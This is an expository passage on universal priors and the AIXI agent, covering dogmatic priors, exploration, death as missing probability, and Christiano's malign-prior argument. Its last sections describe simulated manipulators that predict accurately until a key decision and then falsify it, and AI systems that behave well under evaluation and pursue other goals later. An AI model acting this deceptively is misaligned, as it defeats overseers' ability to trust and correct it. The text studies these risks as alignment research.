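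For a coin, the factor is $\theta^\theta(1-\theta)^{1-\theta}$, which equals 1 at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$ and falls to 1/2 at $\theta = 1/2$. Sharpening therefore never reduces a coin's prior density by more than half, and it adds at most one bit to the total loss on any sequence. It creates no point masses, so a sharpened uniform prior still gives universal generalisations zero probability. The effect can be larger in significance testing, where Bickel combines the adjustment with another group's argument to get default thresholds of 0.01 or 0.001 instead of 0.05 or 0.005.

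Bickel (2016), in *Computable priors sharpened into Occam's razors*, earlier claimed to derive the same factor from the universal prior. The derivation uses the probability that the next symbol of a process matches a symbol drawn from $M$'s normalised prediction, and gives its limit as $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy per symbol in bits. This limit appears to be wrong. $M$'s predictions converge to the true probabilities, so for a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, the chance of a match converges to $\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2$. At $\theta = 0.9$ that is 0.82, whereas $2^{-H}$ is 0.72. The proof subtracts two quantities whose errors are small only relative to the length of the data, so the difference between the errors need not vanish. The two formulas agree for fair coins and dice. The formula with squares corresponds to what Bickel (2020) calls the collision prior, so the argument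 from $M$ supports that version.

Bickel's adjustment also disagrees more fundamentally with Solomonoff's idea of simplicity. A fair coin has a very short description, and the forum post's mixture gives $\theta = 1/2$ extra weight for that reason. Bickel's factor penalises the fair coin most, because it has the highest entropy of any coin. The adjustment favours predictable processes, and whether that is sensible depends on how the process arose. Bickel advises against applying it when the prior already reflects known physical frequencies, such as the measured spread of biases from a coin factory. Unpredictability that comes only from measurement error shouldn't count either.

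Sharpening a whole context tree would also prevent the sum over trees from factoring, which is what makes CTW fast. The entropy per symbol weights each context by how often it occurs, and that frequency depends on the parameters at all the leaves, so the leaves would no longer be independent. Sharpening each leaf separately keeps the factorization but gives a different prior.

### What each prior can never learn

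| Prior | What it never learns | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule or KT | That an endless run of ones has no exceptions | Probability zero, however long the run |
| Either mixture with point masses | The sequence 010101… | Close to 1/2 for every symbol |
| CTW with depth 10 | A 1 after every 100 zeros | About 1/91 for each 1 |
| CTW with any fixed depth | The whole numbers in binary, written end to end | No lasting advantage over guessing |

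Laplace's rule and KT also fail on the alternating sequence, and sharpening any of these priors leaves its blind spots where they were.

In the third row, a tree of depth 10 uses the same context after the eleventh zero as after the hundredth. This context of ten zeros occurs 91 times in each cycle, and a 1 follows it only once. Even with the best parameters for that context, the tree loses about 7.9 bits in every cycle. A tree of depth 100 avoids this loss and needs only 101 leaves, because it splits only along the run of zeros.

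Other patterns need far bigger trees. Suppose each symbol copies the one twenty places earlier, with an error one time in ten. A short program can express this rule, but a context tree must split on the nineteen symbols in between before it reaches the one that matters, so it needs $2^{20}$ leaves, about a million. The regret bound guarantees an advantage over guessing only after nearly seven million symbols. CTW can learn this pattern in principle, but not from a few thousand observations.

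Greater depth does not help with the sequence in the last row. It begins 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, and in the long run every block of a given length appears equally often. Each context of at most $D$ symbols is therefore followed by zeros and ones in equal proportion, so no tree of that depth can average less than one bit per symbol. A program of a few lines prints the sequence, so $M$'s total loss on it is bounded.

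Willems and colleagues mention a version of CTW with no limit on depth. Its loss per symbol approaches the lowest possible value for any source whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in a single long run. This guarantee is much broader, but the predictor is still computable, so Putnam's construction produces a sequence it never learns.

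## What happens when the prior belongs to an agent that acts?

Every prior discussed so far has belonged to a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent also chooses actions, and it sees only the results of those it takes. Its mistakes about the other actions can last forever, even if its prior gives the truth a positive weight.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now an environment $\nu$, which gives the probability $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ of the first $t$ percepts if the agent takes the first $t$ actions. Percepts can depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. AIXI's beliefs are a universal mixture over all lower semicomputable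 environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

A policy $\pi$ chooses each action on the basis of the history so far. Its value in $\nu$ is the expected total reward, with discount factors $\gamma_t$ that make distant rewards count for less:

$$V_\nu^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \sum_{e_{1:t}} r_t\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}), \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t < \infty$$

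Here $\pi$ picks the actions, and dividing by $\Gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi$$

No program can carry out this maximisation, although agents such as MC-AIXI-CTW approximate it with a context-tree mixture in place of $\xi$.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a theorem that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. No similar guarantee holds for actions it avoids. Suppose two environments respond identically to action A but differently to action B. As long as the agent chooses only A, both environments give the data the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged from the prior.

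Solomonoff's bound limits a predictor's total error by the complexity of the true hypothesis. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter concludes that no useful bound for an agent can depend on complexity alone. For example, an agent in one world gets a reward of 1 at every later step if it opens the left door first, and 0 if it opens the right door first. In a second world, the doors are swapped. Both worlds have short programs, but any policy averages at most half of the available reward in at least one of them.

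### How a dogmatic prior works

Leike and Hutter show that some universal priors make AIXI stick to a bad policy. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and any universal mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts exactly as $\xi$ does while the agent follows $\pi$. After the first action that $\pi$ would not take, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Then choose a small $\varepsilon$ and mix the two:

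$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The result is still a universal mixture, because $\xi$ contributes a positive weight for every environment.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability. The posterior weights therefore stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. After a history $h$, continuing with $\pi$ is worth $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ under both. Deviating is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value in the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The action that $\pi$ recommends is therefore the only optimal one whenever

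$$V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon.$$

Suppose an agent has two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.3 at every step and lever B gives 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\xi$ contain only the true hypothesis, let $\pi$ be "always pull A", and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The dogmatic hypothesis, under which any pull of B leads to hell, then has weight $1/1.1$, or 90.9%. Pulling A is worth 0.3 under both hypotheses, while pulling B is worth $0.091 \times 0.9 \approx 0.082$.

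| Weight of the dogmatic hypothesis | Value of always pulling A | Value of pulling B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.45 | B |
| 66.7% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Tie |
| 90.9% | 0.30 | 0.082 | A |

After a million pulls of A, the weight of the dogmatic hypothesis is still 90.9%. A single pull of B would refute it, because the hypothesis assigns probability zero to a reward of 0.9. The agent never makes that pull, so it forgoes 0.6 in reward at every step. If A's reward were only 0.05, the agent would try B at once and discover its mistake.

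The same prior would do little harm to a predictor that only forecast the percepts while someone else pulled the levers. Dominance would limit the predictor's total regret against $\xi$ to $\log_2(2/\varepsilon)$, or 4.3 bits.

A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI do badly at a task in which universal prediction works well. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. The prior has this effect only if the agent looks ahead. If only the next reward counts, following $\pi$ has almost no value whenever $\pi$ is about to make an obvious mistake, so the condition fails and the agent deviates from $\pi$.

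Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its value in a universal mixture. AIXI gets the top score if the test and the agent use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses a different machine. Conversely, any computable policy, even "do nothing", can get almost the maximum score if the test's reference machine is chosen to suit it.

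These results show that giving every environment a positive weight does not guarantee good behaviour. They use purpose-built machines, so they do not show that AIXI would behave badly on an ordinary one.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI is also Pareto optimal regardless of the machine, as Hutter proved in 2002. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and better in at least one. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves the corresponding result for the Bayesian mixture as a predictor, under most of the performance measures it considers.

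For agents, Pareto optimality is trivial because every policy has it. Suppose a policy $\sigma$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history $h$, at a time when later rewards still count. Consider an environment that replays the percepts of $h$ and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action, and 0 forever otherwise. There $\pi$ does better than $\sigma$, which contradicts the assumption.

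The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only needs to store a finite history and one action. Every policy, including AIXI and "always pull A", is therefore Pareto optimal in any class that contains all the computable environments.

### Making the agent explore

Asymptotic optimality is a more demanding standard. It requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value achievable from its current position to shrink to zero in every environment in the class. The strong version requires the gap itself to go to zero with probability one, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. AIXI meets neither version. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong version and that some policies meet the weak one under certain discount functions.

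Occasional random actions are not enough in general, though several better methods exist. Suppose the agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and lever B shows its true payoff only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of exploring at those steps add up to 1, so the agent may never see the payoff.

BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore developed in his 2013 thesis, explores in bursts whenever it expects the results to change its posterior by more than a threshold, which it lowers over time. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts become rarer.

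Inq also seeks information, but it decides at random when to do so. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes how Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$. At each step, it takes the action recommended by a given expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to $1/(m^2(m+1))$. In the lever example, pulling B would remove 0.44 bits of uncertainty. Pulling A does not change this figure, so Inq eventually tries B with probability one. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof does not apply because Inq's policy is random.

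Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis from the posterior, follows the best policy for it until most of the discounted reward has been collected, and then draws again. With a weight of 9.1% on the true hypothesis, the agent takes 11 draws on average to try B. An optimistic agent acts on whichever hypothesis predicts the highest reward, so it would pull B immediately.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main condition |
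|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | The average gap tends to zero | The agent's horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | The gap tends to zero with probability one | The horizon stays bounded |
| Thompson sampling | The expected gap tends to zero | The class is countable |
| Thompson sampling | Total lost reward grows more slowly than time | Mistakes are recoverable and the discounting is well behaved |
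| Optimism | The gap tends to zero | The class is finite or compact |

All of these guarantees also require the true environment to be in the class. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the results for Thompson sampling, and *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) gives those for optimism. For deterministic environments, the 2012 paper also bounds the number of steps at which an optimistic agent falls short of optimal value by more than a given amount.

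Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard. In a counterexample from Leike and colleagues, a detour may open at some unknown time and lead to a higher reward. No matter how often the agent finds the detour closed, hypotheses under which it opens later keep their weight. The agent therefore checks infinitely often, and each check reduces its reward by a fixed amount.

Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose one lever is certain to give a reward of 0.999, and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayesian agent that sticks with the first lever loses 1 unit of reward compared with the best policy. Thompson sampling loses about 500 because it searches for the lever that gives 1.

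These limits also don't indicate how long the agent will take. Inq chooses a ten-step expedition with probability at most 1/1,100 at each step, and it must choose the expedition ten times in a row to complete it. The probability of completing it from any given starting point is therefore below $10^{-30}$.

### Exploring a dangerous world

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. If it falls into a trap where every action gives a reward of 0, anything it does from then on is optimal. If the dogmatic hypothesis is true in the lever example, the agent that always pulls A gets a reward of 0.3 forever, while Inq, Thompson sampling and optimism all end up in hell and still satisfy their guarantees.

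Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a general version of this. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to almost maximal rewards forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must then keep trying everything, because each untested course leads to a large reward in some computable environment. With probability one, any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent is therefore eventually destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction.

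Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, explores by handing control to a mentor. It defers more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability of deferring falls to zero over time. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is weaker, since Mentee may never learn about actions the mentor avoids, but it doesn't require the agent to try every dangerous action.

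Exploration therefore removes the prior's influence on beliefs only by having the agent try the actions that the prior predicted would be dangerous. When mistakes are irreversible, the danger has to be judged before the agent acts. A mentor can make that judgment, or the agent can rely on its prior.

### Would a better reference machine help?

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters for prediction. Leike and Hutter conclude that no such theorem can hold for AIXI. One might still exclude contrived machines by requiring short translators to and from an ordinary machine.

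This requirement works against another of their constructions, the indifference prior. For an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps, they define a machine that reads $m$ random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first $m$ actions. Each action is as likely to be flipped as not, so the percepts no longer depend on what the agent does, and every policy is optimal. Running ordinary programs on this machine takes $m$ extra bits, which is a lot for a long-lived agent.

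The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. Running ordinary programs on its machine takes only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which rounds up to four for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, but it is also short when the policy is simple, such as "always pull A".

Restricting the environments is more effective. Leike and Hutter point to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always return to any state. If its horizon also grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. The result is possible because hell cannot exist in such a class, but this also makes the class a poor model of a world where some damage is permanent.

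### Missing probability as death

AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, so the probabilities of the possible percepts may add up to less than one. For an agent, the shortfall affects which action is best.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If no percept arrives, the agent has no history to act on, so the interaction ends. They prove that a value-maximising agent treats this exactly like entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0.

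Adding a constant to all rewards normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it can reverse them because the implicit reward for death stays at 0. Death is the worst outcome when rewards are between 0 and 1, and the best when all rewards are negative. In the negative case, an agent that knows its environment will choose certain death whenever it can. Martin and colleagues suggest that this could make a dangerously capable AI system shut itself down, though they note that a suicidal agent would pose other risks.

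An agent that has to learn its environment also becomes overconfident about survival. Suppose it gives equal weight to a world with a 10% chance of death at each step and to an otherwise identical safe one. Only death could count as evidence against the safe world, and the agent would not live to observe it. Surviving 20 steps has a probability of $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ in the risky world and 1 in the safe one, so the posterior probability of the risky world falls to 11%. If the world really is risky, the agent still has a 10% chance of dying at the next step.

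Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero along the course it actually follows, even if the true risk does not. AIXI may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. It may only mean that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions. They therefore treat a semimeasure as a set of probability measures, each of which distributes the missing probability differently among the possible continuations.

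An agent with a set of probability measures needs a rule for choosing a policy. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any measure in the set. The agent picks the policy that makes this lowest value as high as possible.

Their "perilous" environment shows the difference. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that no further percept arrives. The discount factors are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. Under the death reading, always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth

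$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \tfrac23,$$

because the probability of still receiving rewards at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$.

Under the ignorance reading, rewards continue, and in the worst case each is the lowest possible. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, not 0, which adds $\sum_t 2^{-t}(1-2^{-t}) = \frac23$ to the value of action 2. Subtracting 3 from both rewards shows how a shift affects the values under each reading.

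| Reading of the missing probability | Rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Death | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | Action 2 |
| Ignorance | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 | Action 2 |

Under the ignorance reading, the shift lowers both values by 3 and does not change the choice. The two readings coincide when no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then has the same value as death. In that common case, Wyeth and Hutter recover the usual definition of value.

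A technical advantage of the ignorance reading is that the resulting value can be approximated from below if the utility function is continuous and a program can approximate both it and the agent's beliefs from below. Under the death reading, this doesn't hold in general when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a well-motivated way to normalise the semimeasure instead. The choice of reading should depend on what causes the gap. If the gap is a chance of death, the ignorance reading leads an agent in the perilous environment to accept a 50% risk of death at every step for one extra unit of reward.

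### Other agents of the same kind

AIXI's guarantees assume that the true environment is in its hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing another AIXI is outside this class. The class contains only lower semicomputable environments, and AIXI's own behaviour is not lower semicomputable.

Smaller classes of hypotheses have the same difficulty. Suppose two players repeatedly show each other a coin. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Each believes that the opponent always shows heads or always shows tails, so each responds to the opponent's last coin. Both start with heads. In the second round, the player who wants a match shows heads again and the other switches to tails. The first player has now seen both heads and tails, which rules out both of its hypotheses. Adding "responds to the last coin" to the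 class would not help for long, because the best response to the larger class is a more complicated strategy that the larger class does not contain.

Economists say a player's prior has a "grain of truth" when it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies of Bayesian players whose priors are over that class.

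*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that use the oracle. Given a program and a probability $p$, the oracle answers whether the program prints 1 with probability above $p$. The answer is correct unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case the oracle may answer at random.

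The oracle's random answers avoid a contradiction like Putnam's. A program could ask the oracle whether it will print 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and at that threshold the oracle may give either answer.

The class then consists of every environment that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. For any lower semicomputable prior, a program with the same oracle can also compute a Bayesian agent's best policy over this class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, concludes that the class therefore includes environments containing other, equally powerful Bayesian agents.

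*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to any finite number of actions and percepts. The solution is limit-computable, like the predictions of $M$.

A prior can contain a grain of truth, meaning it gives the other player's real strategy a positive weight, and still be dogmatic. The agent may never try the move that would reveal that strategy because it considers the move too likely to lead to hell. The exploration methods are therefore as necessary here as they are for a single agent.

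### Agents inside their environment

AIXI's formula also treats the agent as separate from its environment. The agent receives percepts from the environment and sends back actions, but no hypothesis describes the process that chooses those actions. A physical agent is part of its environment, and other parts of that environment can inspect, copy or damage it.

The most direct remedy is to put a single universal prior on the sequence of actions and percepts, so that the agent also predicts its own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies this variant under the name "joint AIXI". Researchers had usually assumed without proof that it fails, and the paper finds both positive and negative results.

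One obstacle is that the agent chooses its actions by maximising over its beliefs, not by sampling from them. This maximisation is harder to compute than any hypothesis in the class, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not guarantee that the agent will learn to predict its own actions.

Reflective oracles also offer a way around this obstacle, because a program can query them about its own behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses them to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The agent can include itself in its predictions, but it needs an oracle that no physical machine can provide exactly.

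## Can hypotheses contain agents that manipulate the predictions, and does a speed penalty stop them?

Some of the programs that contribute to the universal prior $M$ simulate universes, and some of those universes may have intelligent inhabitants. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants could influence $M$ on purpose. Anyone who relied on $M$ for an important decision might then be acting on predictions that these inhabitants had chosen. Researchers call a prior with this flaw malign.

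### Christiano's argument

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, introduces the idea with an imaginary programming language, python^10, in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. Python has a command, `exec`, that runs quoted text as an ordinary program. The shortest python^10 program for nearly any task therefore uses `exec` to run ordinary Python. That program also has any security flaws that ordinary Python has, even if the designers of python^10 had removed them from their own language.

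$M$ may favour a similar detour. Suppose we want to predict what someone will type next. One program simulates our universe and reads out the typing. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and copy out the typing. The detour takes far longer to run, but $M$ does not penalise running time, and the other universe might have simpler laws.

Such manipulation matters only if short programs can describe inhabited universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have done it in as little as 6 bytes, which Xu counts as about 4 bytes of information. He guesses that 8 more bytes could specify a starting pattern from which intelligent life would evolve, and that 2 more could specify a rule for reading the output, such as sampling one cell at long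 intervals. He rounds the total to 16 bytes and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. The 8-byte estimate is the most doubtful, since nobody knows whether a pattern of 64 cells can lead to intelligent life.

The inhabitants must then discover that they can affect $M$. They could work out the laws of their universe, notice that a short program describes it, and look for places that a simple output rule would probably read. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could control its output by moving the iron.

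The inhabitants would also need a reason to act and a way to succeed. For example, if people elsewhere use $M$ to decide which program to run, the inhabitants might want that program to serve their own goals. They would copy the data accurately until the decision, so that their universe keeps its posterior weight, and then alter the prediction.

Finally, the agents' weight must be comparable to that of the intended hypothesis, which describes the real source of the data. They can increase their weight by concentrating on a few targets. Xu supposes that they care only about users whose reference machine makes the agents' universe especially simple, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and only about the one decision in a thousand that is important. Ignoring everything else multiplies their weight on these targets by $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

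### Where the comparison of weights is decided

Suppose the data come from a camera. The intended hypothesis has to simulate our universe and specify where the camera is. Picking out one cubic metre among the $4 \times 10^{80}$ in the observable universe takes 268 bits, and picking out one second of its history takes another 59.

The manipulators don't need this address, because they choose the camera for its importance. If they want to influence a trillion different records, they can give each a trillionth of their weight, which adds 40 bits. But a program without any manipulators could also search our universe for records on which someone bases an important decision. It would need a definition of importance, which is listed at 60 bits in the table.

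| Part of the description | Camera found by position | Camera found by importance | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 100 bits | 100 bits | 96 bits |
| Rule for reading the output | 327 | 60 | 16 |
| Chance that the inhabitants interfere (1%) | – | – | 7 |
| Choice among a trillion records | – | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 427 | 200 | 159 |

The 96 and 16 bits come from Xu's estimates, and the 100 bits for our universe are a guess. With these numbers, the manipulators' total is 268 bits lower than the total for the search by position and 41 bits lower than the total for the search by importance, so they control almost the whole prediction. But if the simplest output rule they can control takes 100 bits instead of 16, their total rises to 243 bits, which is 43 bits higher than the total for the search by importance.

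The answer therefore depends on a few dozen bits, and nobody can estimate these lengths that accurately. Christiano thinks it very likely that an advanced civilisation could deliberately create some signal that is easier to specify than "an important record". Critics think a direct definition of importance could be just as short or shorter. The choice of reference machine could make either description the shorter one.

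Xu also argues that 1,000 bytes for a universe is very little compared with the data we condition on before an important decision, which contain at least a megabyte of information. This doesn't help the manipulators, because the intended hypothesis has to account for the same megabyte, and only the difference in length between the two hypotheses affects the odds.

In a version by Wei Dai, the manipulators' universe has the same laws as ours and differs only in its starting conditions. The laws then add the same length to the descriptions of both universes, so the comparison depends only on the starting conditions and the directions for finding the data. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, likewise reduces the problem to whether the manipulators' physics takes longer to describe than a pointer to the particular predictor in our world, and he isn't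 sure which is longer.

### Could the inhabitants control the output?

A monotone machine's output tape is write-only, so the inhabitants of a simulated world cannot see what the machine prints. For every program that prints a 1 when some event occurs, an equally short program prints a 0 when the same event occurs. The inhabitants therefore seem unable to make either symbol more likely.

Christiano replies that the inhabitants would send the whole known record, followed by the symbol they want predicted. A program that swaps zeros and ones would get the record wrong from the first symbol, so the data would eliminate it. The inhabitants could also use many channels at once. Their chance of hitting the right channel may be tiny, but so is the chance that an output rule reads our camera. This answers the symmetry argument, but it leaves open how many of the likely output rules a civilisation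 could control.

Interference also takes computing power that the inhabitants could use for other things they value. Xu answers that once the inhabitants have worked out how others use $M$, they can apply the results to many targets, and that some universes may have resources to spare. A user could increase the computing power needed by making the reference machine depend on precise historical details that are hard to simulate. If the inhabitants couldn't predict the machine, they would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gained by concentrating on favourable ones.

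Civilisations with opposing goals might also cancel one another out. Xu suggests they could instead share the influence by lottery, with each of 100 civilisations acting with probability 1%, or that the simplest universe might outweigh the rest. All this assumes that they care about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.

Xu points out that a program that predicts correctly for $N$ symbols and then cheats need not be longer than one that simply predicts correctly, because its inhabitants can decide when to switch, so the program doesn't have to specify it. Wyeth replies that something must still single out the moment. Only a few moments have short descriptions, and these become rarer as data accumulate, much as $M$ assigns the most probability to the sun not rising after round numbers of days. He accepts that the danger could still last for many years.

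### What the convergence bound leaves open

Solomonoff's bound limits how often the manipulators can cheat. If they start with a lead of 41 bits and give the true next symbol a probability of 1%, they lose 6.6 bits each time, so six such errors use up nearly the whole lead. In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth concludes that enough data will remove the manipulators' influence in any computable world. The guarantee fails if the data depend on $M$'s predictions, because $M$ is not computable, so such a world lies outside its hypothesis class. Wentworth therefore expects the problem to disappear once researchers have a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

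Christiano replies that the manipulators can save their errors for decisions on which the user gets no feedback. A single irreversible decision would be enough. The bound does not prevent this, because it limits the total error but not the harm from any one error.

A more basic objection is that nobody in a computable world can run $M$. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist asks what it could mean for inhabitants of such a world to search for users of $M$, since they can neither use $M$ nor simulate anyone who does. One reply to the post is that manipulating a method takes less computing power than running it. Programs that solve the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, so a simulated agent might use a faster method to predict a slower predictor's output.

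That is plausible for computable approximations, but the argument then requires the manipulators to understand the particular approximation, and the approximation to be good enough to contain them. Counting bits for $M$ does not establish that any practical predictor meets both conditions.

### Does the problem come from simplicity?

In another review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple hypotheses and whose hypotheses directly describe its own observations. Such a reasoner needs "bridge rules", which connect a theory of the world to what it sees. In the table, the 327 bits for finding the camera are a bridge rule.

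She illustrates this with a story in which seven wizards summon a being, the Holy One, to save their world. The being soon understands that world's physics but cannot explain why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea. The theory that someone is simulating the Holy One explains this, because simulators would be interested in the person who makes the important decisions. The being therefore concludes that it should serve the simulators.

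Wyeth accepts part of this diagnosis. $M$ does not assume from the start that a computer inside the world is doing the predicting, so under $M$ that viewpoint is surprising and needs explaining. He compares the result to arguing that God must exist because one is a thinking being and not a rock.

As a remedy, Kosoy proposes using hypotheses about the physical world that need no bridge rules. She says malign hypotheses would remain possible but lose their enormous advantage in length. Christiano doubts this is enough. If a user wants to ignore any hypothesis with a probability below one in a billion, the intended hypothesis must still come within 30 bits of its best rival.

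Christiano and Wyeth doubt that the problem matters much in practice. The argument has no obvious logical flaw, but it requires many favourable conditions to hold, and the manipulators could easily fall behind an importance-based program. Still, it shows that a prior can contain simple hypotheses that predict well for a long time and then fail at the worst moment.

### What does a running-time penalty change?

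Xu suggests that a speed prior might weaken the manipulators, because their universe has to run until intelligent life evolves, learns physics, simulates other worlds and gains control of an output channel. Another program might print the same data much sooner.

Under the speed priors, however, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Suppose the manipulators' 159-bit program takes $10^{150}$ steps, while an ordinary statistical model that predicts the data equally well has 10,000 bits and takes $10^{12}$ steps.

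| Prior | Penalty for the manipulators | Penalty for the statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 159 bits | 10,000 bits |
| $S_{Kt}$ | 657 bits | 10,040 bits |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | 816 bits | 20,040 bits |
| $M$ with a limit of $10^{20}$ steps | Excluded | 10,000 bits |

Both speed priors still favour the manipulators by thousands of bits. A program that simulates our universe to find the camera would also be slow, so only the difference in running time between the two simulations matters. If the manipulators' extra computation makes their program $10^{30}$ times slower, its penalty under $S_{Kt}$ rises by 100 bits. That would reverse the 41-bit lead in the earlier table but not the 268-bit one.

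A strict time limit does exclude the simulated universe. A commenter on Wyeth's post recommends predicting with all programs below a fixed length and running time. This keeps an error bound like Solomonoff's relative to every program within those limits. Another commenter objects that the limits would usually exclude a full simulation of our universe too. The best remaining hypothesis might then be an efficient learning program with goals of its own, which could make a few well-timed errors without violating the bound.

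Kosoy thinks speed priors are vulnerable for a similar reason. A hypothesis may only need to reason about what simulators would probably want, as the being in her story does, rather than simulate the manipulators step by step. This could take far less time than running a universe.

### Is the fastest program honest?

Some alignment researchers hope that speed penalties can prevent a different kind of manipulation, in which an AI system behaves well during training because it expects to be evaluated, then pursues another goal when it can. They call such a system deceptive, and conjecture that for tasks that don't require deception, the fastest program that reaches a given level of performance is not deceptive.

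The reasoning is that deception takes extra work. An employee who just wants to do a task well only has to think about the task. One who wants to replace the boss must also consider who is watching, what they expect and when to act. If both do the task equally well, the honest employee needs less thought.

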